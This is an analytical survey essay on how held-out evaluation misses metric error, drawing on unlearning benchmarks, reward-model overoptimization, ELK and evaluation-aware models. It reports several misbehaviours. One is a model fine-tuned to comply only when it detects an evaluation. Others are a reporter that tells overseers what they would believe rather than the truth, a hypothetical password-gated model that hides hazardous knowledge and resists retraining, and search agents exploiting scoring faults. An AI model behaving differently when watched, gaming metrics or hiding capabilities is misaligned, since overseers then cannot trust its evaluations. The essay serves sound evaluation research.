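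The proof takes a few lines because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The argument therefore depends on whether such pairs of models exist. Santos-Grueiro offers a small demonstration using a version of the open model Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned to comply when a prompt carries explicit signs of an evaluation. The model complied perfectly when those signs were present and behaved differently when prompts conveyed the same purpose without them. Ordinary fine-tuning was enough to produce this behavior, but it was produced deliberately, so the demonstration does not show how often it happens by accident.

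A toy example in the same paper involves no deliberate deceit. An agent must cross a grid that contains lava, and blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another steers by the guardrails and gets lost without them. A third also favors short routes, and cuts across the lava when it sees few guardrails. After deployment, the guardrails are missing half the time. Testing on another thousand layouts with guardrails would not tell the three agents apart. Even a rise in failures after deployment would not, by itself, distinguish the agent that gets lost from the one that takes shortcuts.

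Every test in science is finite, but sampling theory covers unseen prompts from the same source, so 200 random questions support a claim about the millions that the tester could have drawn. The theorem concerns differences that lie outside what the tester could sample. Background knowledge can still help there. If a developer has good reason to think that training could not have produced a model like B, then A is the better guess. The test itself leaves the odds between A and B unchanged, though it may rule out many other models.

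A model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use only as far as its observations let it tell the two apart. Let I be the information, in nats, that its observations carry about which situation it is in, when both are equally likely. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any kind of action can differ between the two by at most √(2I). To guarantee a difference below 10 percentage points, I must stay under 0.005, which is less than 1% of the information needed to tell them apart with certainty. If the test is a perfect copy of real use, the difference is zero. Volkswagen's software was at the other extreme, because it could recognise a test from the steering wheel and the speed pattern.

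### The two reporters

The best-known thought experiment of this kind comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A part of the system called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system then carries out a sequence whose predicted picture looks good to people. In some sequences, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still looks good. To predict that picture, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the tampering will occur.

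The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to know the answer. Two different reporters would get every training question right. The "direct translator" translates what the predictor has computed about the scene into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. In simple scenes people believe what is true, so the two answers always agree. The reporters disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and then the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

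Holding out some of the simple scenes doesn't separate the two reporters, because both get every simple scene right. Adding hard scenes with human labels makes the misleading reporter score higher. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and are fooled in 20 of them. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and scores 100%, while the direct translator, which tells the truth, scores 98%. The metric error is now plus 2 points for the human simulator and minus 2 for the direct translator. A fresh set labelled by the same people would tend to rank them in the same order, so the held-out score would tend to confirm the wrong choice.

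Christiano and colleagues try several ways to build a dataset that would separate the two. For example, a trusted person could tamper with the vault and label the scene, knowing what an onlooker would miss. Those labels would rule out a reporter that imitates the onlooker, but not one that imitates a more careful person who checks for every trick people could think of. Such a reporter would still fail if the AI system used a physical effect that nobody understands. If AI assistants extended human knowledge, people could recognise more tricks, but still not all of them. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data is not enough in the worst case, and that training must also include something that favours the direct translator when both fit the data equally well.

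That has proved difficult too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers respond strongly to changes in the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator would ignore much of that state. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider. Its answers vary as required but are no more truthful.

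This is all worst-case reasoning. Christiano and colleagues count a strategy as a failure if they can describe any coherent situation in which it would go wrong, however unlikely, and they say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. The thought experiment therefore shows that either reporter could get a perfect held-out score, but it does not show how likely training is to produce the bad one.

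### What the argument assumes

The case against relying on held-out scores rests on five premises:

1. The held-out material had no influence on the method.
2. The construct has a true value that is distinct from the metric's score.
3. The metric errs by the same amount on both sets.
4. The evaluator has only the scores to go on.
5. Models that the metric misjudges actually occur.

If the held-out material did influence the method, through a leak or repeated use, the argument gets stronger. Some of the overfitting that raises the development score then also raises the held-out score, so comparing the two may miss overfitting as well as metric error.

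An operationalist would deny that the construct has a value apart from the score, but would then have to give up any claim broader than the score itself. A more practical difficulty is that subtracting V from a score requires a common scale, and nobody has a unit for honesty. The average used for the refusing model was one choice among several, since a developer might care far more about harmful requests than harmless ones. The indistinguishability argument avoids this problem because it needs only two models that differ in the property, which can be one that a model either has or lacks.

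The premise most open to challenge is that the error is equal on both sets. Randomly splitting one pool guarantees this, apart from noise. If the held-out material is of a different kind, equal error is no longer guaranteed, and some choices of material will expose some flaws. For example, harmless prompts would have exposed the refusing model at once. The argument therefore applies fully when the held-out set is more of the same material. For other material, whether it applies depends on the flaw.

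Evaluators can often look at more than scores. The researchers in the Quran study found memorised verse numbers by reading the agents' programs, and someone who read the refusing model's replies might notice that they were identical. Reading outputs cannot distinguish two models whose outputs match completely, because Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers full transcripts as well as total scores. Evidence from inside the models could distinguish them, but a detector that reads internal activity is also a metric, so the same argument applies to any two models for which it gives the same result. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than to a habit specific to the test.

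The refusal figures address whether misjudged models occur, but only for one kind of metric. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) provides broader evidence. The researchers trained models repeatedly on the same data with the same design, changing only details such as the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The models did equally well on held-out data from the same source, but their results varied on tests that probed particular weaknesses. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. The models had similar scores but not identical outputs, so they fall short of the pairs in the theorem. They do show that equal held-out scores are routinely compatible with different behaviour elsewhere, even when nobody is trying to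 game a test.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which the data itself makes the wrong feature useful for prediction. In one example they take from earlier research, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Held-out photographs from the same source would contain the same kind of ink, so the network would score well on them too. But it would have no ink to rely on in a clinic that used it before a doctor had marked the skin.

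### Overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law

The argument treats overfitting and metric error as different problems. In *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2022) argues instead that overfitting is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Developers cannot train a model directly on what they care about, so they train it on a proxy. At first, performance on both the proxy and the goal improves. Then performance on the goal stops improving while the proxy continues to rise, and with further training, performance on the goal often gets worse. Sohl-Dickstein sees the same pattern in schools that teach to a test, and suggests that the remedies for overfitting may also work outside machine learning.

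Overfitting and Goodhart's law can be described with the same mathematics. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, which is μ = V + b in different notation. They treat overfitting as the case where the goal is average performance on all possible data and the measure is average performance on a sample. In their model, the damage from pursuing the measure depends on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. For most of their results, they assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, but *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) removes this assumption. Goodhart's law also covers more than overfitting, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* cites at least four mechanisms behind it.

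Whether a remedy for overfitting also helps when the metric is wrong depends on what the remedy relies on. Sohl-Dickstein calls early stopping the most effective protection against catastrophic overfitting. Developers stop training when the model's performance on separate validation data gets worse. This works because the validation score follows the goal more closely than the training score does. For the refusing model, the developer would watch the refusal rate on separate harmful prompts. That rate would climb to 100% and stay there, giving no signal to stop. Another of his remedies, making the model larger, can also reduce overfitting, but he calls it a terrible idea to make institutions blindly better at pursuing misaligned goals.

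When developers train a language model to maximise a learned reward, they often penalise it for moving far from the original model's behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that this penalty can work when errors in the reward are independent of true value and extreme errors are very rare. When extreme errors are more common, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward even with the penalty and be about as useful as before training. Reward scores alone do not show whether the errors are independent of true value, because each score is the sum of the two. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the penalty had about the same effect on true value as stopping training early, although this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

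Sohl-Dickstein is right that the two problems have the same form, and some remedies do carry over. But sampling luck changes with every fresh sample and averages out as the sample grows, while metric error stays the same in each new sample of the same kind. He preserves this distinction when he says that he trains on a proxy dataset and also on a proxy objective. Fresh data can reveal the harm done by the proxy dataset, but to find the harm done by the proxy objective, someone has to measure the goal by other means. The researchers in the reward experiments could do this because they had set up a separate "gold" reward model to stand for the truth, and could see its score fall while the proxy's continued to rise.

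## Suppression scored as unlearning

Unlearning research provides the clearest case of a metric that measures the wrong thing, because researchers have found a second way to look for the knowledge a model has supposedly lost. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has specified knowledge. A developer could instead train a new model without the relevant documents, but that usually costs too much for a large model, so most methods alter the finished model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

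*Removal* takes knowledge out of a model's weights. *Suppression* stops the model from showing knowledge that its weights still hold. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that most unlearning methods for generative AI aim at suppression, and are more like the training that teaches a chatbot how to behave than like deletion.

### A criterion for removal

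Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by comparison with a history in which the fact was different. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. In a second history, it dates from 1949, every document gives that year, and a developer trains a model and applies the unlearning method in exactly the same way. If the method removes the fact, nobody can tell from the finished weights which history produced them. The weights may still differ because training involves chance, but not in a way that depends on the year.

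Let θ be the weights after training, U the unlearning procedure and Y the correct answer. The method fully removes the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity supplies about another. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the answer is worth one bit. Suppose that someone who has the weights can name the right year 90% of the time, by whatever means. Then the mutual information is at least 1 − h(0.9), or about 0.53 bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. If that person does no better than chance, the weights may still hold anything up to the full bit, because a better technique might find it.

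A model can even get every question wrong and still fail the criterion completely. If it answers 1949 in the first history and 1948 in the second, anyone who notices the pattern can reverse the answers. The discussion below Roger's essay *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* has a similar example, a model in which every fact about Harry Potter has become its opposite.

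The criterion applies only to facts that people can't guess. General knowledge rules out a founding date a million years ago, so the choice has to be between dates as close as 1948 and 1949. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no criterion with measures of how much information was unlearned and how much remains. Information about a target counts as unlearned if only the original model's internal representations contain it, and as residual knowledge if the unlearned model's representations also contain it.

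### What low accuracy leaves open

Most evaluations of unlearning test a model with questions on the subject it is meant to forget, before and after unlearning, and report how far accuracy has fallen. Many use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security hazards. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, notes that methods that change a model's weights assume its answers to held-out questions are enough to show what knowledge remains.

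Low accuracy shows that the method affected the model's answers. But removing knowledge and completely suppressing it can both reduce accuracy to chance. When they do, the indistinguishability argument implies that no number of new questions of the same kind can distinguish them.

The structure of language models helps explain why suppression is common. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) divides a model into a backbone, which turns text into internal representations, and a decoder, which turns those representations into words. Training can make the decoder insensitive to a fact, so that almost no information about it reaches the output. But changing the decoder doesn't reduce the information in the representations, because that depends only on the backbone.

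The results in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with suppression rather than removal. The paper extends the TOFU benchmark to five languages. In TOFU, developers teach a model facts about 200 fictitious authors, then try to make it forget some of them. Unlearning acted mainly on the later layers and left the early layers, whose representations the languages share, largely intact. A single adjustment to the model's internal activity restored 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model.

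Scores can also fall because the metric is too narrow or the model's output has degraded. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with an impolite persona. On held-out prompts, the models repeated less of what the original would have said, which a conventional score counts as forgetting. Yet each method either left the rudeness in place or severely damaged the responses. In two cases the text was so degraded that the persona could be validly judged in only 3 of 250 responses for one and 19 of 250 for the other.

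### Retraining on some facts, testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed an experiment that can distinguish suppressed facts from removed ones. They start with independent facts, meaning that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest, and apply an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on the others. If the method removed the facts, this retraining cannot bring back the others, because the facts are independent. If the method only made the model unlikely to produce answers of this kind, retraining may undo the effect for all the facts.

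Their main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Three datasets covered facts it had learned in its original training: the years of major twentieth-century events, exam questions grouped into subjects with little in common, and a version of WMDP in which no two questions rely on the same facts. For each dataset, they used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing.

The paper tested three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the unwanted texts badly and other texts well. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the model's internal activity on unwanted texts and preserves it on others. The third method trains the model on incorrect answers. The main comparison limited each method's strength so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%.

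Gradient difference and RMU substantially reduced accuracy on the unlearned facts, and training on incorrect answers reduced it less. After retraining, accuracy on the test facts returned close to its original level in every case. Deeb and Roger calculate a recovery rate by dividing this accuracy by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets.

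Most of the knowledge had survived, but the 88% recovery rate overstates how much, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. Suppose the original model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly. A recovery rate of 88% then corresponds to an accuracy of 52.8%, which restores about 79% of the original model's lead over guessing. Even complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 42%, since guessing gets 25% of the questions right. Each accuracy also has a margin of error of up to 5.5 points.

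Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. For the historical dates, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, and retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the test facts. Roger concludes in his essay that current techniques are "much closer to refusal training than to information removal".

This test also uses held-out facts, but it reveals hidden knowledge because the researchers retrain the model and ask the same questions again. Before retraining, the unlearned model does badly on the test facts, as it would on any fresh questions of the same kind. The researchers hold out the test facts so that retraining can't simply teach the model the answers.

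This works only if the facts are independent. Deeb and Roger checked this with a fourth dataset of invented people and random birth years. A model that had never learned these birth years reached at most 31.2% on the test part after training on the rest, not far above guessing. The same check is harder for real facts because the model has already read about them.

### Where the retraining test falls short

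The invented birthdays also produced the main exception. The model had learned them through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training after its original training. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model answered nearly all the birthday questions correctly, those rates correspond to an accuracy close to that of the model that never learned the birthdays. The two methods may have removed the birthdays or hidden them in a way the test could not detect.

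Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They tried only one dataset taught by fine-tuning. But TOFU also teaches its fictitious facts this way, so a method that does well on TOFU may do worse on knowledge from a model's original training.

Even a low recovery rate would not prove that the facts had been removed. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tested a milder version of this. They taught a model the birthdays by adjusting only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first. They also trained the model to keep other people's birthdays, so that it could not hide birthdays in general. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back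 to 83%. They caution that the result may not carry over to more natural cases.

The discussion below Roger's essay describes a hypothetical model that would pass the test with hazardous knowledge still in its weights. The model uses that knowledge only when the prompt contains a password, and its developer has made it resist retraining. One reader worried that a model could also fail the test unfairly. Perfectly deleting everything about Harry Potter might leave such a distinctive gap that the model could fill it in after a little retraining on related text.

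Independent facts reduce that second risk, but a developer who wants to remove a skill may not find any. Programming, for example, is hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about each other. Deeb and Roger therefore don't claim that their test can show whether a model has lost a capability.

### Newer methods under the same test

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the retraining test to newer methods. A language model's internal activity varies strongly along a few directions and weakly along many others. They found that unlearning mostly changes the strong directions, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. Two additions, CIR and their own MCU, concentrate the unlearning on the weak directions. MLP Breaking, another basic method, pushes the output of certain layers away from its original values.

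The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on the WMDP computer security questions and 65.1% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

| Method | Security questions after unlearning | Security questions after retraining | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
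| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

The usual score would have misled anyone choosing among these methods. RMU and the last combination differ by less than 3 points after unlearning, but by 23 after retraining. RMU with both additions ranks last of the six on the usual score, but it had the third-lowest accuracy after retraining.

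The best result, 31.6%, is close to guessing, which suggests that some knowledge may be removable. But Xiao and colleagues designed MCU to resist retraining, and a method can resist retraining without removing any knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested an earlier technique that was supposed to resist retraining, and they recovered the knowledge by searching more thoroughly over training settings.

### Six models after training on arithmetic

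Deeb and Roger's test requires already having some of the unlearned facts. In August 2026, one researcher published a small study that required none of them. The researcher took six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made with a different method for unlearning hazardous biology, and trained them further on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The original model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions.

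| Unlearning method | Biology before arithmetic | Biology after | MMLU before arithmetic | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |

Training on arithmetic problems doesn't teach a model biology, yet the RMU model regained 92% of the biology accuracy it had lost. Its MMLU score fell slightly, so a general improvement is an unlikely explanation. The gradient difference model is harder to interpret because its MMLU score more than doubled from the level of guessing. This suggests that unlearning had damaged the whole model and that training on arithmetic repaired some of the damage. If so, its low biology score was poor evidence of targeted forgetting, and the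 later rise doesn't reliably measure how much biology knowledge had been hidden. The NPO and NPO-ILU models wrote incoherent text, so their higher scores may reflect a change in which answer option they tended to choose.

The researcher also tested whether the models were refusing to answer. In the ILU-RMU model, an intervention cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but biology accuracy did not rise. Something other than refusal was therefore suppressing the knowledge in this model, so the comparison with refusal training is only an analogy here.

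A different intervention on the models' internal activity raised biology accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9% for RMU and from 34.3% to 57.9% for ILU-RMU. The researcher then read a sample of the models' explanations for answers that had changed. Only 40% of the explanations from RMU and 47% from ILU-RMU contained sound reasoning for the correct answer. In the rest, the reasoning contradicted the chosen answer or did not support it.

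Some of this poor reasoning was there before the intervention. On questions the two models had answered correctly all along, 63% and 60% of their explanations were sound. These samples were small, and an even smaller, unblinded check after the arithmetic training found a similar pattern. Multiple-choice accuracy can therefore overstate both how much knowledge unlearning removed and how much usable knowledge an intervention restores. A few correct, well-reasoned answers are enough to show that a model still has some of the knowledge, but measuring how much requires a better metric.

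### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

Researchers also use "unlearning" to mean undoing the influence of particular training documents. Someone who withdraws consent for the use of their data may want this regardless of what the model can say about them. Success here means matching a model trained from scratch without those documents. Low accuracy on questions about the documents is therefore the wrong target, because that model may still answer correctly if other documents taught it the same things.

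Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call this goal "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose nearly the opposite, reserving "machine unlearning" for undoing the influence of specified documents and using words such as "suppression" or "editing" for other goals. Both groups object to using one term for claims that need different evidence.

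Yoon and colleagues show how this affects benchmarks. TOFU's main score compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten, but several later papers drop the comparison and count a model's failure to reproduce the answers as success. RWKU, a benchmark about real-world knowledge, has no such reference model, and WMDP measures only a drop in accuracy.

They also describe a company that trains a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use. The company could later make the model fail on those exact problems without removing the skill the model gained from them. Similar new problems would test for that skill, but the result would mean little without comparison to a model that had never seen the disputed solutions.

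Small image classifiers take little compute to retrain, so Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten models without one class of pictures and compared them directly with models that had unlearned it. Judged by accuracy, a method called SCRUB looked perfect, scoring 0% on the forgotten class and 99% on the rest. They then measured how similar each model's internal representations of the forgotten pictures were to those of the ten retrained models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another model retrained without the class averaged 0.800. SCRUB averaged 0.517, which was lower than the 0.580 of the original model before any unlearning. They also prove that a model can match a retrained model's output on every example and still have different representations, because its last layer can compensate for differences in earlier layers.

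But a difference from retrained models doesn't prove that knowledge remains. Yong and colleagues trained the models on five pictures from the forgotten class and counted the rounds they needed to recognise it. Seven of the ten retrained models succeeded, in 44 to 48 rounds. Models unlearned with a method called SSD needed only 25 to 35, which suggests that they had kept something useful. Models unlearned with another method, Amnesiac, were very unlike the retrained models, with a similarity score of just 0.087, but they failed in all three attempts and showed no sign of hidden knowledge.

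*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) looked for side effects inside language models by measuring how much 12 unlearning methods changed the sensitivity of a model's predictions to its weights. It found that methods with similar forgetting scores could make very different changes. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU shifted this sensitivity by 7.05% for hazardous texts and 6.04% for texts from the same fields whose content the model was supposed to retain. The margins of error for these two figures overlap. The shift for general text was only 0.24%. The paper treats a large shift as evidence that the model changed, not as proof that it lost the knowledge.

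### When suppression is enough

Many companies never release their models' weights, so their users can only send messages and read replies. Removing knowledge that never appears in a reply may therefore seem unnecessary. Yoon and colleagues agree that preventing disclosure is often enough when the aim is only to control outputs, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not strictly require removal.

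The law sometimes requires only suppression. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on the right to be forgotten. It required Google to stop showing certain search results to users in the EU, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. Suppression would not satisfy a law that required removing training data. Some suppression also depends on knowledge, since a filter must recognise Spiderman to block pictures of him.

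*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for copyright requests that a model stop reproducing a song or book word for word. Here the model's output is what the metric should measure, so fresh prompts are a sensible way to check that the suppression carries over. One of the paper's procedures stopped the requested text almost completely, though its training data was chosen with the evaluation in mind and it also harmed the model's performance on other content.

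Hazardous knowledge is different because some users will search for prompts that extract it, so a random sample of ordinary questions supports a claim only about ordinary use. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested four unlearning methods on TOFU, and several produced models that closely matched one that had never seen the forgotten authors. Under adversarial prompting, between 72.8% and 84.3% of responses leaked forgotten information, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. When the questions were asked plainly in seven other languages, only 2.95% of responses leaked, so even testing on a different kind of new material could have given false reassurance. The study used 40 questions about two fictitious authors and an automated judge that also counted partial leaks. Human checks agreed with the judge in seven of ten cases.

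Private weights can still change, because companies continue to train their models and some let customers fine-tune them. If training on arithmetic can restore suppressed biology knowledge in a small open model, a routine update might unintentionally do the same in a private one. How often this happens in large commercial models is unknown.

The model might also use the knowledge itself. Roger argues that removing knowledge of virology or known software vulnerabilities from an AI system would make it harder for that system to act against its developers. Suppressing replies to users offers less protection, because the system might still use the knowledge when it acts. Removal has limits too, since a capable system could work out the missing facts or read them in a document.

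*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) treats suppression as sufficient against verbatim copying of copyrighted text, but calls for "true forgetting" of hazardous knowledge, meaning that the model should be equivalent to one trained without the specified data. It reports that none of the reviewed methods reliably achieves this. The distinction drawn by Triantafillou and colleagues implies that even true forgetting may not be enough if the model can learn the same hazardous facts from the remaining data.

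### The evidence each claim requires

If a developer claims only that a model doesn't reveal certain knowledge in ordinary use, the right evidence is a held-out score on fresh questions like those users ask. To claim that people can't extract the knowledge from the product, the developer has to let skilled testers attack the complete system, including its filters, and repeat the tests after updates.

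To support a claim that particular documents no longer influence a model, researchers need to compare that model with ones trained without the documents. When retraining is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues accept a substitute as long as researchers state what it is, such as the last version of the model saved before it was trained on the documents.

To test a claim that knowledge has left the weights, testers have to intervene in the model in several ways. They need facts that nobody could guess, and controls for general damage and for anything the intervention itself might teach. If they clearly recover the knowledge even once, the claim is false. Failed attempts support the claim only as far as the testers would probably have succeeded if the knowledge were still there.

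## What happens when research agents search against a flawed metric

A research agent can try hundreds of methods and keep whichever scores highest. If the metric has a flaw, part of the winning method's score probably comes from that flaw. Under simple assumptions, we can calculate how large that part is and how much of it a held-out set would reveal.

### How much of a winning score is real

Suppose each method's development score is

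S = V + b + N,

where V is the method's true value, b is the metric error and N is sampling noise. Measure each from its average over all the methods the agent might try, so that all three have mean zero. Suppose also that they are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.5. The variances add, so S has a variance of 2.5. For normal variables, each component's expected size is its share of the variance multiplied by the total. If the agent chooses a method that scored 5, then

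E[V | S = 5] = 5 × 1/2.5 = 2,

E[b | S = 5] = 5 × 1/2.5 = 2,

E[N | S = 5] = 5 × 0.5/2.5 = 1.

On a held-out set of the same kind, V and b stay the same and the noise is new, with an expected value of zero, so the expected held-out score is 4. The team can see the fall from 5 to 4, which is the luck term in the three-part split, but not the fall from 4 to 2, which is metric error. Even if the held-out set were large enough to eliminate the noise, the team would know only that V + b is exactly 4, and the expected value of V would still be 2.

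The calculation assumes that the agent chose the method only for its score, that the error is the same on both sets, and that the methods are independent, so the losing scores carry no information about the winner. Under these assumptions, the result is the same whether the agent tried ten methods or ten thousand, although the best of 750 would score roughly 5.

Selection still helps in this example, since a method picked at random has an expected true value of 0. But the visible fall is a poor guide to the hidden one. Suppose the methods differ more in how much they benefit from the flaw, so that b has a variance of 4. A method that scores 5 now has an expected held-out score of about 4.5 and an expected true value of about 0.9. The visible fall, from the original score to the held-out score, has halved to about 0.5 points, while the hidden fall, from the held-out score to the true value,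 has grown from 2 points to about 3.6.

A flawed metric's effect on the search depends on how much its error varies between methods. An error that adds the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so selection can't exploit it (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*).

The normal distribution also makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one method in a thousand triggers a fault in the scoring script that adds 20 points. An agent that tries 300 methods will probably miss the fault, and its winner will have an expected true value of about 1.8. If the agent continues until it finds a method that triggers the fault, that method will win with a score of around 20. The fault is unrelated to V, so the winner's expected true value is 0, and the extra search has made the result worse. If the same script scores the held-out set, the held-out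 score will also be around 20.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing a metric is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. Which one applies depends on how likely very large errors in the metric are. The assumption that the error is independent of the true value matters less when very large values of both are rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) found in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect in that case.

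### The reward model experiments

Researchers measured this effect in language models before research agents were in common use. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers and then scores new answers in place of those people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model so they could measure the goal cheaply. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

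They then optimized answers for the proxy's score, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers to a prompt and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. The average gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd), with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. The researchers chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

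One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. The top answer by proxy score out of a hundred was a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results on single prompts are erratic, and the top answer out of 30,000, about a pothole, had a higher gold score than the sponge.

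Gao and colleagues also derived the formula behind the 5, 4 and 2 above. In it, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, so independent, normally distributed error can't explain the fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep scoring them higher after the extra length has stopped helping.

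Held-out data had only a small role in this study. The researchers set aside 10% of the comparisons to measure how well each proxy predicted the gold model's preferences. The paper does not specify whether the prompts behind the proxy and gold curves were new to the proxy, so the study does not cleanly demonstrate that a proxy score on held-out prompts can rise while true quality falls.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, did use separate prompts for training and scoring. They trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and scored them on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For each proxy, they found the n at which the gold score peaked, which a developer without a gold score could not do. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and √log M is only 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons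 than at 600. They conclude that optimizing a reward resembles choosing among independent normal variables using noisy information, much as in the selection example above.

The pattern persists with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions was rewarded for meeting written criteria. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score rose to 72%. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that combining several proxies reduces the problem somewhat, and notes that larger proxies and more data also help but aren't always feasible.

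A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons may not predict how robust it is to optimization. Gao and colleagues did find weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before scoring an answer. These models consistently beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once developers optimized a language model against them.

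### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. This is a problem in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In the study, the weak model was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong model was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion.

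The metric was "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

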